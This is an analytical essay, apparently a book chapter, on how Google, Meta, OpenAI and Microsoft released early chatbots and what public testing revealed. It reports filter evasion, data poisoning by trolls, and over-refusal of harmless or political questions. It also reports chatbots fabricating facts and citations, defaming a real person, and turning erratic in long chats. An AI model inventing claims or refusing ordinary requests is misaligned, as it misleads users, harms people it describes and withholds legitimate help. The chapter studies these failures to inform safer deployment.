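Google (2022) explained in its announcement for New Zealand why it was moving slowly. Product experts had tried to make the model fail and found subtle faults that a year of internal testing had not removed. LaMDA could still stereotype people by gender or culture, and it sometimes failed to answer harmless messages because it could not tell them from hostile ones. Google had added filters and ways to keep conversations on topic, which had "minimised the risk, but not eliminated it". It considered outside feedback the most useful next step, and asked users to mark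 replies as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

Deborah Raji, a researcher who specialises in auditing AI systems, objected in remarks to The Verge, quoted by Quartz, that people could get only "a skewed understanding of how the system works" when Google decided which prompts to allow. A conversation about dogs can show whether LaMDA stays on topic, but it reveals very little about how LaMDA would answer someone who had mixed alcohol with painkillers. If LaMDA behaved well in the app, that could be because the model was safe or because the app kept users from raising difficult topics.

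Raji's objection and Google's worry are compatible, because they concern different people. Google had good reason not to let every visitor type anything into a model with known faults. That reason is much weaker for an experienced auditor, who expects bad replies and is looking for them. Google could have let a few dozen auditors ask the model anything while limiting the public to conversations about dogs.

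The narrow tasks also limited what Google could learn. Ratings of conversations about dogs do little to predict what people will type into a general chatbot or how it will answer. ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing* contrasted Google's restrictions with Meta's release of BlenderBot 3, which had opened to the American public that month with far fewer limits on what people could discuss.

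### Two developers leave

By then two of LaMDA's main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had left Google. They founded Character.AI in November 2021, and the LaMDA paper credits them with work done "while at Google". Shazeer later said in an interview that the brand risk was too great for large companies to launch anything fun.

Character.AI opened a test version to the public on 16 September 2022, six months before Google opened its own chatbot. Users could invent characters, including versions of celebrities and fictional figures, and publish them for others to talk to. The site recorded hundreds of thousands of interactions in three weeks. By January 2024 it had 3.5 million visitors a day, most of them aged 16 to 30.

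Some users formed strong attachments to these characters, a gradual effect that LaMDA's safety score did not measure. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after a months-long emotional relationship with one of its chatbots. The company barred people under 18 from chatting with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired Shazeer back and licensed the company's technology, agreed to settle this case and several related ones. They did not disclose the terms, and the settlement did not determine whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

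The departure of Character.AI's two founders from Google shows a limit to what one company can achieve by withholding a model. Google kept LaMDA's weights, but the founders knew how to build a similar system and took that knowledge to a start-up with less reputation to lose. They might have left even if Google had been less cautious, and Google's caution did not make Character.AI release its product as it did.

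### Bard

Google's approach changed quickly after OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. In December, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, defended the company's restraint at a staff meeting that month, saying that Google had more reputation at stake than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively.

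On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a general chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. Microsoft presented a new chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the next day. Google first gave Bard to trusted testers, then opened a waiting list to adults in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In May it dropped the waiting list and extended Bard to about 180 countries and territories. It renamed the product Gemini in 2024.

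Bard made its first well-known mistake in an advertisement, before the public could use it. It claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had done years earlier. The groundedness score was supposed to count unsupported claims like this one. After the mistake, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

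Some employees thought the launch was premature. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that one tester had called Bard "a pathological liar" in internal discussions, and another had warned that its scuba diving advice would probably lead to serious injury or death. Google had labelled Bard an experiment and told users that it could be wrong, but such warnings do little to protect users who still believe dangerous advice.

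Competition from ChatGPT almost certainly determined when Google released Bard, but there is weaker evidence that Google would never have released a chatbot without it. Google took about two and a half years to go from publishing the Meena paper to offering a demo in which users could chat about dogs. It then opened a general chatbot to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's release. However, Google had been widening access since May 2022, so it might have released something similar later without a rival.

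### Did the caution prevent harm or only delay it?

Waiting can reduce harm permanently if the developer uses the time to improve the model. Judging by the LaMDA results, if users had sent 100,000 messages as provocative as those in Google's test, the largest model would have given about 12,000 unsafe replies before fine-tuning and 4,800 afterwards. People who first used a Google chatbot in 2023 avoided the less safe version. Meena was probably even less safe, though Google published no comparable score for it.

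This argument justifies waiting until the fine-tuning worked. The LaMDA paper appeared in January 2022, and it is less clear what Google gained from the following 14 months. Its staff reported finding more faults and adding more protections, but the company released no new figures on the same test. It also published no such score for Bard, which used a smaller model and had to answer questions on many subjects, not only dogs.

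Google could partly settle whether safety explained the delay by publishing Bard's results at launch on the 1,458 adversarial turns and any launch requirements it had written before ChatGPT appeared. If Bard met requirements that LaMDA had failed a year earlier, the delay made the released chatbot safer. If Google loosened the requirements in the winter of 2022, or had never set any, safety did not determine when it released Bard.

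The other part depends on what people did instead. Someone who would have asked LaMDA for medical advice in 2022 might have asked nobody, searched the web, or used another company's chatbot. Google's restraint prevented harm only to the extent that these alternatives were safer. Researchers could roughly estimate what people did from surveys of early users and records from rival services. Character.AI's popularity suggests that at least some of the demand went to rival chatbots.

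## BlenderBot 3, 2022–23: an open demo run as an experiment

Meta opened a demo of its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022, the same month Google began admitting people to AI Test Kitchen. Any adult in the United States could use the demo and type whatever they liked. Meta said in advance that it expected some offensive replies. It wanted to record what the public typed, publish the conversations for other researchers, and train a better chatbot on them. Because Meta did publish them, outsiders can estimate how often BlenderBot 3 misbehaved and with which users. Nobody outside Microsoft can do this for Tay.

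Meta made the largest version of BlenderBot 3, which had 175 billion weights, by fine-tuning its earlier language model OPT-175B on conversations and related tasks (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Before each reply, the system determined whether to search the internet and whether to look up its notes on what the user had said before. If it searched, it generated a query, copied a relevant passage from the results, and used that passage in the reply.

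### Why paid testers were not enough

Developers often collect conversations for training by paying people to chat. Shuster and colleagues objected to relying on this because it costs too much on a large scale and because the instructions largely determine what the workers talk about. If a company pays people to discuss a hobby, for example, it learns little about what they would bring up unprompted. Meta AI added in its launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), that researchers cannot predict or simulate every situation on their own.

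The best evidence for this argument came from the demo itself. Meta had trained the demo's safety classifier on Wikipedia comments and three collections of messages from paid workers. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) tested the classifier on these sources and on conversations from the demo. They used a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe messages a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The classifier scored between 80 and 94 on the older collections but only 51 on the demo conversations. After the researchers added reviewed messages from the demo to its training data, it scored 98 on messages from the demo.

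These figures exaggerate the gap. The classifier had screened replies throughout the demo, so the unsafe replies that reached users were ones it had missed, and almost any filter scores poorly when tested on its own mistakes. Retraining also lowered the classifier's score from 86 to 79 on one of the older collections, in which paid workers had written deliberately difficult messages. Still, the rise from 51 to 98 suggests that the demo contained patterns that the older collections lacked.

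Meta ran a small public trial before launching BlenderBot 3, using advertisements to attract visitors, but the trial did not prepare it for the launch. Press coverage and social media posts then brought in a different crowd. According to Xu and colleagues, the trial visitors had triggered the safety classifier less often than these later users and had talked much less about divisive politics or about Meta.

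One piece of evidence suggests otherwise. For *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper to the launch report, reviewers read 527 messages from 81 early conversations. They judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of users' messages overall. The equivalent figure after the launch was 10%. But with only 81 conversations, a few very rude people could account for the difference.

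### The safeguards

Visitors had to be over 18, be in the United States and accept Meta's terms. The technology site Input quoted the statement they had to tick, which included a warning that the bot was likely to say untrue or offensive things and the promise "I agree not to intentionally trigger the bot to make offensive statements". Under the terms, Meta could publish conversations for research, and users were not to include personal information. Meta could share a conversation unless the user unticked a box on the chat screen.

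A safety classifier and a list of risky keywords checked each message from the user. If either found a problem, the chatbot changed the subject. Otherwise the model drafted a reply, which went through the same checks before the user saw it. The classifier used the earlier conversation as well as the latest message, so it had some chance of catching replies that were harmful only in context. Meta had also written fixed replies for users who seemed to intend self-harm and for medical topics such as covid, so that the model would not generate its own answers in those cases.

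A chatbot that keeps changing the subject seems evasive or confused. Meta AI acknowledged this but preferred safety, even if the conversation became duller for the time being.

Users who got a bad reply could press a thumbs-down button, choose a reason such as "Rude / Inappropriate", and explain what the chatbot should have said. A permanent banner warned that the model had faults, and an FAQ page gave an email address for complaints.

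BlenderBot 3 did not learn during conversations. Meta planned to retrain it in large batches after filtering the data, so a user could spoil their own conversation without affecting the next visitor's. Silicon UK's *Meta Gathers AI Data As Chatbot Calls Zuckerberg ‘Creepy’* contrasted this approach with Tay's.

Meta knew that the safeguards would sometimes fail. In the adversarial part of the four-setting test devised in 2021, the model without its filters had given flagged replies to 27.8% of inputs. Shuster and colleagues also published conversations in which people got past the filters.

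Meta decided separately how to release the weights. Anyone could download the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion weights. Meta restricted the largest version to applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories because it expected the potential for misuse to grow with a model's size. The public could therefore chat with the largest model but not download it. Meta said it followed Dinan and colleagues' framework of release questions in making these decisions.

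Meta limited the demo to the United States. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, wrote that this probably spared the company trouble with countries such as Germany, which do not tolerate Holocaust denial. But it also meant that later versions would learn only from Americans.

### The first days

The chatbot's statements drew press coverage almost immediately. Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, described screenshots from Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter. In some, BlenderBot 3 said that Donald Trump was still president, and in another it said that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich".

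Other replies were merely odd or embarrassing. The chatbot claimed to be a Christian and a plumber. According to Geo News (2022), it told the BBC that Mark Zuckerberg's company "exploits people for money", while Meyer found that it had also called Zuckerberg "a good businessman". ABC 17 News' *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who advised people not to take such systems seriously because they do not understand the world they are talking about.

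That advice is little help to a person whom a chatbot accuses of a crime. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch politician who had served ten years in the European Parliament, was working at Stanford University when a colleague tried the demo. The New York Times' *What Can You Do When A.I. Lies About You?* (2023) reports that the colleague asked BlenderBot 3 "Who is a terrorist?" and it named Schaake.

Meta had designed most of its safeguards for other problems. The question was not abusive, and the reply contained no slur for a filter to find. Schaake was not the user, so she had not accepted any terms or seen any warning. A banner saying that the chatbot makes things up gives some protection to the people who read it, but much less to the people the chatbot makes things up about. The Daily Dot's *‘AI cannot be an excuse’* also covered the case, and its headline is a good summary of the objection.

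Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, replied to the early coverage on 8 August. She wrote that it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses", but that public demos were important for building robust chatbots. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged 0.11% of the replies as inappropriate.

Meta kept the demo open, whereas Microsoft had withdrawn Tay. Meyer thought Meta's decision was reasonable, because few people would want a company to discover such faults after a full launch. Meta also had a better reason to continue than Microsoft did, because only the person who prompted a reply saw it, unless they shared it.

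The demo was still running after 17 November 2022, and Meta later used it to test an improved version, BlenderBot 3x, with the public. No clear public record shows when or why the demo closed. The project page, ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*, still lists the demo as live.

### Counting the bad replies

The full collection contained over 353,000 conversations and 6.2 million messages. Xu and colleagues based most of their analysis on the 227,637 conversations from the launch to 17 November. Pineau's count of 70,000 conversations by 8 August suggests that nearly a third of the conversations in that fifteen-week period took place in the first four days, although the two totals may not cover exactly the same conversations.

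The researchers used the demo's safety classifier to sort the conversations. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. The adversarial group included people testing the chatbot's limits and people who simply sent abuse. By this measure, about 30% of participants were adversarial or toxic, despite the promise they had ticked.

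Paid reviewers then read about 13,000 messages, roughly half of them from the chatbot. Three people judged each message, and the majority decided. They found 0.59% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. (The users did worse, at 4.8% and 23.0%.)

These rates give an estimate of the total. If $N$ is the number of replies, $a$ is the share of them in adversarial conversations, and each $p$ is the rate of bad replies in that kind of conversation, then

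$$\text{expected bad replies} = N \times [(1-a) \times p_{\text{standard}} + a \times p_{\text{adversarial}}]$$

The chatbot sent 1,962,639 replies in standard conversations and 799,604 in adversarial ones, so the total $N$ was about 2.76 million and the adversarial share $a$ was 29%. The standard conversations would have contained about 11,600 inappropriate replies and the adversarial ones about 19,200, or about 62% of all inappropriate replies.

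The size of the audience affected the total number of bad replies more than its hostility did. The formula would give about 16,300 bad replies if every conversation had been standard and about 66,300, four times as many, if every conversation had been adversarial. Opening the demo increased $N$ by a much larger factor. Before the launch, Shuster and colleagues had reported results from 9,197 replies by the largest model, and the public demo then produced 300 times as many. Even if every early conversation had been adversarial, the 9,197 replies would have contained only about 220 bad ones.

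These estimates are rough because the reviewers read only about 6,000 of the chatbot's replies. The two rates are probably based on about 25 bad replies in standard conversations and 40 in adversarial ones, so either rate could easily be wrong by a third. "Inappropriate" was also only one of several faults, with separate categories for off-topic and nonsensical replies. A reviewer who had never heard of Schaake might well have seen nothing wrong with the reply about her.

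### Was the sorting circular?

It would be misleading to sort conversations by how much bad language they contain and then report that the worst ones contain the most bad replies. Xu and colleagues call their division "relatively arbitrary" and say it does not separate the two groups exactly.

The classifier blocked the replies it flagged, so the inappropriate replies that reviewers found were ones it had let through. Those replies therefore did not put a conversation in the adversarial group, which makes the method less circular than it looks. Reviewers also judged the users' messages separately and found nearly five times as many inappropriate ones in the adversarial group, which supports the division.

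Some circularity remains. A conversation might count as adversarial because the classifier kept blocking the model's draft replies, even if the user was blameless. A rude reply could also provoke a polite user into swearing. The conversations were short, averaging about 23 messages. The classifier made mistakes, and in any conversation of fewer than 20 messages, a single flag is enough to exceed 5%.

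Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with lower thresholds. The last column here applies the formula to their results.

| A conversation is adversarial if the classifier flags more than | Share of all replies | Bad replies, standard | Bad replies, adversarial | Adversarial share of all bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of messages | 29% | 0.59% | 2.4% | 62% |
| 2% of messages | 53% | 0.3% | 1.9% | about 88% |
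| 1% of messages | 63% | 0.3% | 1.8% | about 91% |

The chatbot's replies were four to six times as likely to be inappropriate in the adversarial group under every definition the researchers used, so the association is fairly solid. But the 62% figure depends on the definition, and rises to 91% under a looser one. The data also do not establish how many of the bad replies users deliberately provoked. To find out, researchers could have people sort the conversations using only what the user typed before each reply.

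### Why users' complaints were a poor measure

Pineau's figure of 0.11% was accurate as a rate of complaints but greatly understated the problem. Over the longer period, users flagged 0.10% of replies as inappropriate, while the reviewers put the true rate at 1.1%, about eleven times as high.

The reviewers also read 2,272 replies that users had marked inappropriate and judged 45.8% of them to be good. Users therefore flagged at most about 1,230 of the estimated 30,800 inappropriate replies, or about 4%.

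Users marked replies as inappropriate at nearly the same rate in standard conversations (0.099%) and adversarial ones (0.104%), although the reviewers found four times as many bad replies in the adversarial group. Users who are trying to get an offensive reply have little reason to flag it.

Flags still helped identify bad replies. Reviewers judged 82.5% of the replies without feedback to be good, so a reply that a user had flagged as inappropriate was much more likely than others to be bad. A developer can use flags to decide which replies to read first, but should not publish the number of flags as a safety rate.

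Another reason for the low count may be that users had to interrupt the conversation to give feedback. In a study of the demo's interface, *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (HCI stands for human–computer interaction), Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) invited 40 people to chat with the bot for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, and then questioned them. Participants said they were willing to give feedback, but one explained that they would not evaluate a chat until it was over. Users may also be less inclined to stop and rate a conversation when it is going well.

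Half of the participants saw a simple abstract face above the chat. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the chatbot's emotional awareness at 3.5 on average, compared with 2.5 among those who saw no face. They also found it more engaging, at 3.8 versus 3.2, but that difference could be due to chance because the researchers compared 13 ratings and had only 20 people in each group. Most participants did not think the face had affected them.

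Xu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a friendly face can encourage friendly conversations, which would reduce the adversarial share $a$. But the face could also do harm, because it did not make BlenderBot 3 any better at understanding emotions, and a lonely or distressed user might trust the chatbot more than they should. Behrooz and colleagues' suggestion to separate the system's voice from the chatbot's was more clearly useful. When a filter blocked a topic, for example, the system could show a short notice giving the reason, and participants found such notices helpful.

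The 40 participants also typically rated the chatbot's offensiveness 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score. They each received $100 for a 90-minute session with a researcher, so they had little reason to provoke it. Even without that effect, they would probably have seen few inappropriate replies, since the rate in standard conversations was about six per thousand.

### The danger of learning from hostile users

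Meta wanted to train its next chatbot on these conversations, but some of the users were trying to make the chatbot worse. Ju and colleagues had built a test called SafetyMix to find out how much damage such users could do. The test used simulated users, and a small safety classifier in place of a chatbot.

The researchers took 200 messages that people had already labelled correctly as safe or unsafe and assigned them to imaginary users, about ten each. In the main test, half of the users were "helpers", whose labels were always right, and half were "trolls", who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all the labels were wrong. The researchers trained the classifier on these labels and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, using a measure on which guessing would give an error of 50%.

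With helpers only, the error was 4%. With half trolls, it was 31%.

The researchers then tried several ways of filtering the data. Each began by training a classifier on part of the data and using it to predict the labels in the rest. One method removed every message whose label disagreed with the prediction. Another removed all messages from any user whose labels disagreed too often. The most successful method did both, removing those users first and then the remaining messages whose labels disagreed.

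| Filtering | Helpers only | Half trolls | Half "gaslight trolls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| By message | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| By user and by message | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of wrong labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Filtering by user helps because trolls tend to be repeat offenders. One strange label could be a mistake, but six out of ten suggest that the user is mislabeling on purpose. Filtering by user alone is too crude, however, because even trolls label some messages correctly, and there is too little training data for the classifier to justify discarding those labels.

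The last column covers a more cunning user, the "gaslight troll", who submits only subtly worded unsafe messages and labels them all safe. Against these trolls, every filter in the table gave a worse result than no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because the training data contained no correct labels for such messages, so the classifier had no basis for identifying the trolls' labels as wrong. They considered such users realistic and left the problem unsolved.

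User feedback was more reliable in the demo than in the SafetyMix benchmark. Reviewers agreed with 91.7% of the thumbs-up ratings in standard conversations and 80.9% in adversarial ones, so people who abused the chatbot still mostly rated it honestly. Xu and colleagues used the ratings to train a model to predict whether reviewers would judge a reply good. Removing unreliable users before training raised its accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%.

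Training the chatbot to imitate its users was the greater danger. When the researchers did this with a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, the share of its replies that an automatic judge rated good fell from about 83% to 79%. This did not surprise them, since reviewers had found a third of the users' messages bad. A developer that trains its chatbot on unfiltered chat logs would be teaching it to imitate the bad messages along with the good.

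### What the demo bought

Meta used the data to train BlenderBot 3x. The researchers used their predictive model and the improved safety classifier to sort the recorded replies into good and bad. They then trained the chatbot to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. For each word in a bad reply, this training pushes the model towards another word that was already among its likely predictions for the same place. After each round, the new version wrote further replies, which the researchers also sorted.

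Paid reviewers rated 85.3% of the original chatbot's replies as good. The figure rose to 88.7% after one round, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Members of the public also seemed to prefer the new version. In 957 further conversations on the demo page, they liked 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% of the old version's, and disliked slightly fewer.

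This is a large improvement, but Xu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on as many new conversations with paid testers, so they could not measure how much of the improvement depended on using the public. The nearest comparison is with the 3-billion-parameter model. Adding existing public conversation datasets to its training left its score from the automatic judge almost unchanged, at about 83%, while adding the demo's replies, sorted into good and bad, raised it to 90.4%. That supports Meta's case for realistic data, although the same judge had helped sort the replies, which gave the demo data an advantage.

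The public's ratings added little. A predictive model trained only on paid reviewers' judgements was 88.8% accurate, and adding filtered user ratings raised this to 89.2%. Users supplied realistic conversations, but Meta still had to pay people to judge which parts were good.

The rise to 94.4% also provides little evidence about how the model responds to hostile users, because the test used only conversations that Meta had deemed safe. Separate experiments on the smaller model suggest that making a model better at conversation does not necessarily make it safer. In the most adversarial conversations, the share of replies that passed the improved safety classifier fell from 64.2% for the original model to 59.8% after the general training.

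The researchers fixed this with safety training. They found unsafe replies in the demo's conversations and replaced each with a polite refusal that named the topic. This alone taught the model to refuse too often, so they added examples of ordinary conversations in which a refusal was the wrong answer. The pass rate in the most adversarial conversations then rose to 99.6%, with almost no loss of quality elsewhere. The researchers had used the same classifier to choose the training examples and to score this test, so the true rate was probably lower. The method relied on many real conversations that had gone wrong, and a demo open only to approved applicants would probably have produced far fewer.

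## Galactica and ChatGPT, November 2022: one demo withdrawn, one turned into a product

On 15 November 2022, while BlenderBot 3 was still collecting conversations, Meta opened another public demo, this one of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific text. Meta took it down on 17 November. OpenAI opened ChatGPT on 30 November. Like Galactica, ChatGPT wrote fluent falsehoods, but OpenAI kept it open. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026.

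### What Meta promised

Meta built Galactica with Papers with Code, an affiliated website for research papers, to help scientists who had too much to read. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues noted in *Galactica* (2022) that a single preprint server was receiving 516 papers a day in May 2022. A search engine can find those papers, but scientists still have to read and combine them. Taylor and colleagues thought a language model could do this by writing literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes, and expected it to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

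The largest version of Galactica had 120 billion weights. Its training text included 48 million papers, reference works, computer code and protein sequences. The researchers used Galactica to help write their paper's abstract. Meta advertised that the model could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and "generate Wiki articles" (VentureBeat, 2023).

Galactica could also suggest references. The researchers put special markers around every citation in the training text, so the model learned to predict which paper an author would cite at a given point. But a language model writes a reference like any other text, by choosing likely words one after another, so it can combine a plausible author with a plausible title and cite a paper that doesn't exist.

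Galactica did well on many tests. It recalled 68.2% of the equations in one test, compared with 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3, and it produced less toxic text than other models. It did much worse on truthfulness, picking the right option on 26% of the 817 questions chosen to measure it. This beat the 21% of Meta's OPT-175B, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that it was still low. They called it "critical" for developers to have some way to verify a model's output before using it in a product, but Meta opened the demo without one.

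### Confident false science

Visitors soon found that Galactica would write about anything. World Culture Pictorial reproduced press reports that Galactica had invented papers, crediting some to real scientists, and had written encyclopedia articles about the history of bears in space. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported that Gary Marcus, who had also criticised BlenderBot 3, asked for an article about himself and judged 85% of it wrong. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found that Galactica cited papers that did not exist.

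Two academics writing in The Conversation asked Galactica about their own fields and found that it had mixed up two similar algorithms in an explanation. This kind of error is much harder to notice than an article about bears in space, which anybody can tell is wrong. The academics argued that an explanation only an expert can check is useless to the people who need it.

People who cannot check a scientific claim tend to judge it by its technical vocabulary, equations and references. Galactica produced all of these whether or not the claim was true. "Grammatical science writing is not the same as doing science," Black wrote in a thread that Vice quoted. He also worried that a false reference could enter a real paper, other authors could copy it, and scientists would collect citations for work they had never done.

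Safeguards like BlenderBot 3's would have done little about this. A safety classifier can learn to recognise abuse from its wording, but a false summary of a paper may use the same vocabulary as a true one. Galactica's low toxicity scores were a real achievement but had little to do with the main complaint. The two academics also cited reports of hate speech, and of Galactica blocking questions that only touched on politics. Google's groundedness score for LaMDA, which measured how many factual replies had support in a source, would have been a more relevant test.

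### Was it misuse?

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was annoyed by the withdrawal. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" he wrote. He compared Galactica to a car's driving assistant, which helps the driver but does not replace them, and said Meta had offered a demo and not a finished product.

The complaint about misuse is only partly fair. A tool for scientists should not be judged by how well it writes a history of bears in space. But Marcus had asked for an encyclopedia article, and Black and the two academics had asked about subjects they knew, all of which were uses that Meta had advertised.

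LeCun had a better argument about the scale of the danger. Marcus had called Galactica a possible "tipping point" for misinformation, while LeCun pointed out that earlier fears about the misuse of language models had largely not come true. The Decoder agreed that no flood of AI-written fake news seemed to have followed the release of similarly powerful open models. It added that scientists might soon turn to general chatbots even less accurate than Galactica. In the newsletter *Artists Rebel Against AI, One Weird Trick Beats Go Model*, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, supported the Galactica team and praised their technical work. The critics had shown that the demo often produced convincing errors, but nobody could tell from three days of screenshots how many would end up in published papers.

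Meta removed the chat page but left the weights available. A curious visitor could no longer try the model, but someone who wanted to mass-produce fake papers could still do so. The removal therefore made little sense as protection against forgers. It made more sense as a way to make sure "people were not misled into using it", the reason Meta's Joelle Pineau gave VentureBeat a year later, because a chat page attracts a less expert audience than a download.

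Pineau said that Galactica "was absolutely a research project" but accepted that Meta had misjudged what people would expect from it and had published no guide to using it responsibly. Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023 and made researchers apply for access. LeCun said this was because of the "vitriol" over Galactica. Someone leaked Llama's weights a week later.

### What OpenAI released on 30 November

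In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "research release" and offered it free during a "research preview". The company wanted to learn about the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses, and ran a contest in which people who reported problems could win up to $500 in credits for its other services.

OpenAI listed ChatGPT's known weaknesses. The model sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect or nonsensical answers. It might claim not to know something, then answer correctly when the user reworded the question. It was wordy, it guessed what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked, and it sometimes followed harmful instructions or showed bias.

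ChatGPT was nevertheless better prepared for hostile users than a model that simply continued text. OpenAI started with a model from its GPT-3.5 series and trained it in stages:

1. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate the assistant.
2. OpenAI took messages the chatbot had written, generated several alternatives to each, and asked trainers to rank them.
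3. It used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate a reply.
4. The chatbot wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and further training made high-scoring replies more likely.

This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Trainers can use it to teach a chatbot to refuse some requests. If they rank a polite refusal above instructions for a crime, the chatbot becomes more likely to refuse similar requests, including ones the trainers never saw. OpenAI also used a separate safety classifier to block or warn about some unsafe content, and expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content.

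The same training is much less effective against falsehoods. OpenAI explained that it had no source of truth to score replies against, and that a more cautious model would decline questions it could answer correctly. Imitation also teaches a model to make things up when trainers write confident answers about things it has not learned, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the trainer knows.

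ChatGPT's refusals hid some gaps in its knowledge. At launch it declined questions about people or current events, saying it had no internet access, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* (2022). Marcus might have got a refusal from ChatGPT where Galactica had given him a mostly false biography. AI researchers who tested ChatGPT still found the faults of earlier models, as the title of one newsletter article, *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, suggests.

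### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI described the launch as a step in its *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing a series of gradually stronger models and learning from how people use each one. The argument is that developers cannot foresee everything people will do with a model, so laboratory tests will miss some failures. If the developer releases a fairly weak model, these failures come to light while the damage is limited, and the next model can have better protections. The public and lawmakers also get time to adjust. In its essay on planning for artificial general intelligence, OpenAI argued that a developer that kept everything secret until it had a very powerful system might get only one chance to release it safely.

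The evidence came from GPT-3, which OpenAI had opened to selected developers in June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared for political disinformation and malicious software, but also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and with people acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles, but a pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

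A laboratory would have been unlikely to discover these things. But OpenAI learned them from a service that began as a private test with a waiting list, and it dropped the list only once it was more confident that it could detect misuse. These discoveries support letting some outsiders use a model early, but they are much weaker evidence on whether to let everyone in at once.

ChatGPT was open from the start to anyone who could create an OpenAI account. OpenAI saw the release as a small step because the technology was not new. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, described it to Will Douglas Heaven as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology. But the audience grew far more than the technology's abilities had. Willison (2023) quotes reporting that employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and a million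 people had used it within five days.

People also disagree about whether lessons from weak models will apply to strong ones. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we think about safety and alignment* that its argument assumes AI improves continuously. If dangerous abilities arrived suddenly, experience with earlier models would be a poor guide to them. People who expected this saw ChatGPT's release as harmful to safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

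A release can also make competitors hurry. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides that could make it change its plans. Google's hurry to open Bard suggests that OpenAI's gradual approach led at least one other company to release less gradually.

### Bing and the long conversation

Microsoft was less open with its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. It presented the chatbot on 7 February 2023 and gave access to a limited group of people in 169 countries. After a week, 71% of users' ratings of its answers were positive.

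Some faults were ordinary errors, such as incorrect financial calculations and trouble with basic questions about what year it was (Fortune, 2023). Other replies disturbed people. GeekWire reported that Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said an encounter with what he called the chatbot's split personality had unsettled him so deeply that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

Microsoft found that Bing's disturbing replies tended to come late in a conversation. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, it wrote that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* called this a very diplomatic description.

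Microsoft suggested two causes. A very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Both faults would get worse as a chat went on, because a chatbot of this kind reads the earlier conversation, including its own messages, before writing each reply. Any angry or emotional reply becomes part of the text it is continuing. Grok's public failure in July 2025 had a similar cause, since xAI's instructions had told it to match the tone of the posts it answered.

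Microsoft then limited users to five turns per chat and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new chat, which cleared the earlier conversation. Microsoft reported that most people found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

That 1% helps explain why a small test could miss the problem. If testers used the chatbot as ordinary users did, there was about a 61% chance that none of 50 chats would be that long, and about a 13% chance that none of 200 would be. The trouble could start at 15 questions, so the chance of seeing no chat of a risky length was lower than these figures. But many long chats went well, so a test that included one could still miss the problem.

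Microsoft concluded that it could not develop such a product "solely in the lab". But a tester could have found this failure in an afternoon by continuing to type. Public use was valuable here because Microsoft learned from it where to look. The company admitted it had not fully envisioned people using a search engine's chatbot for "social entertainment", and some had chatted with it for two hours.

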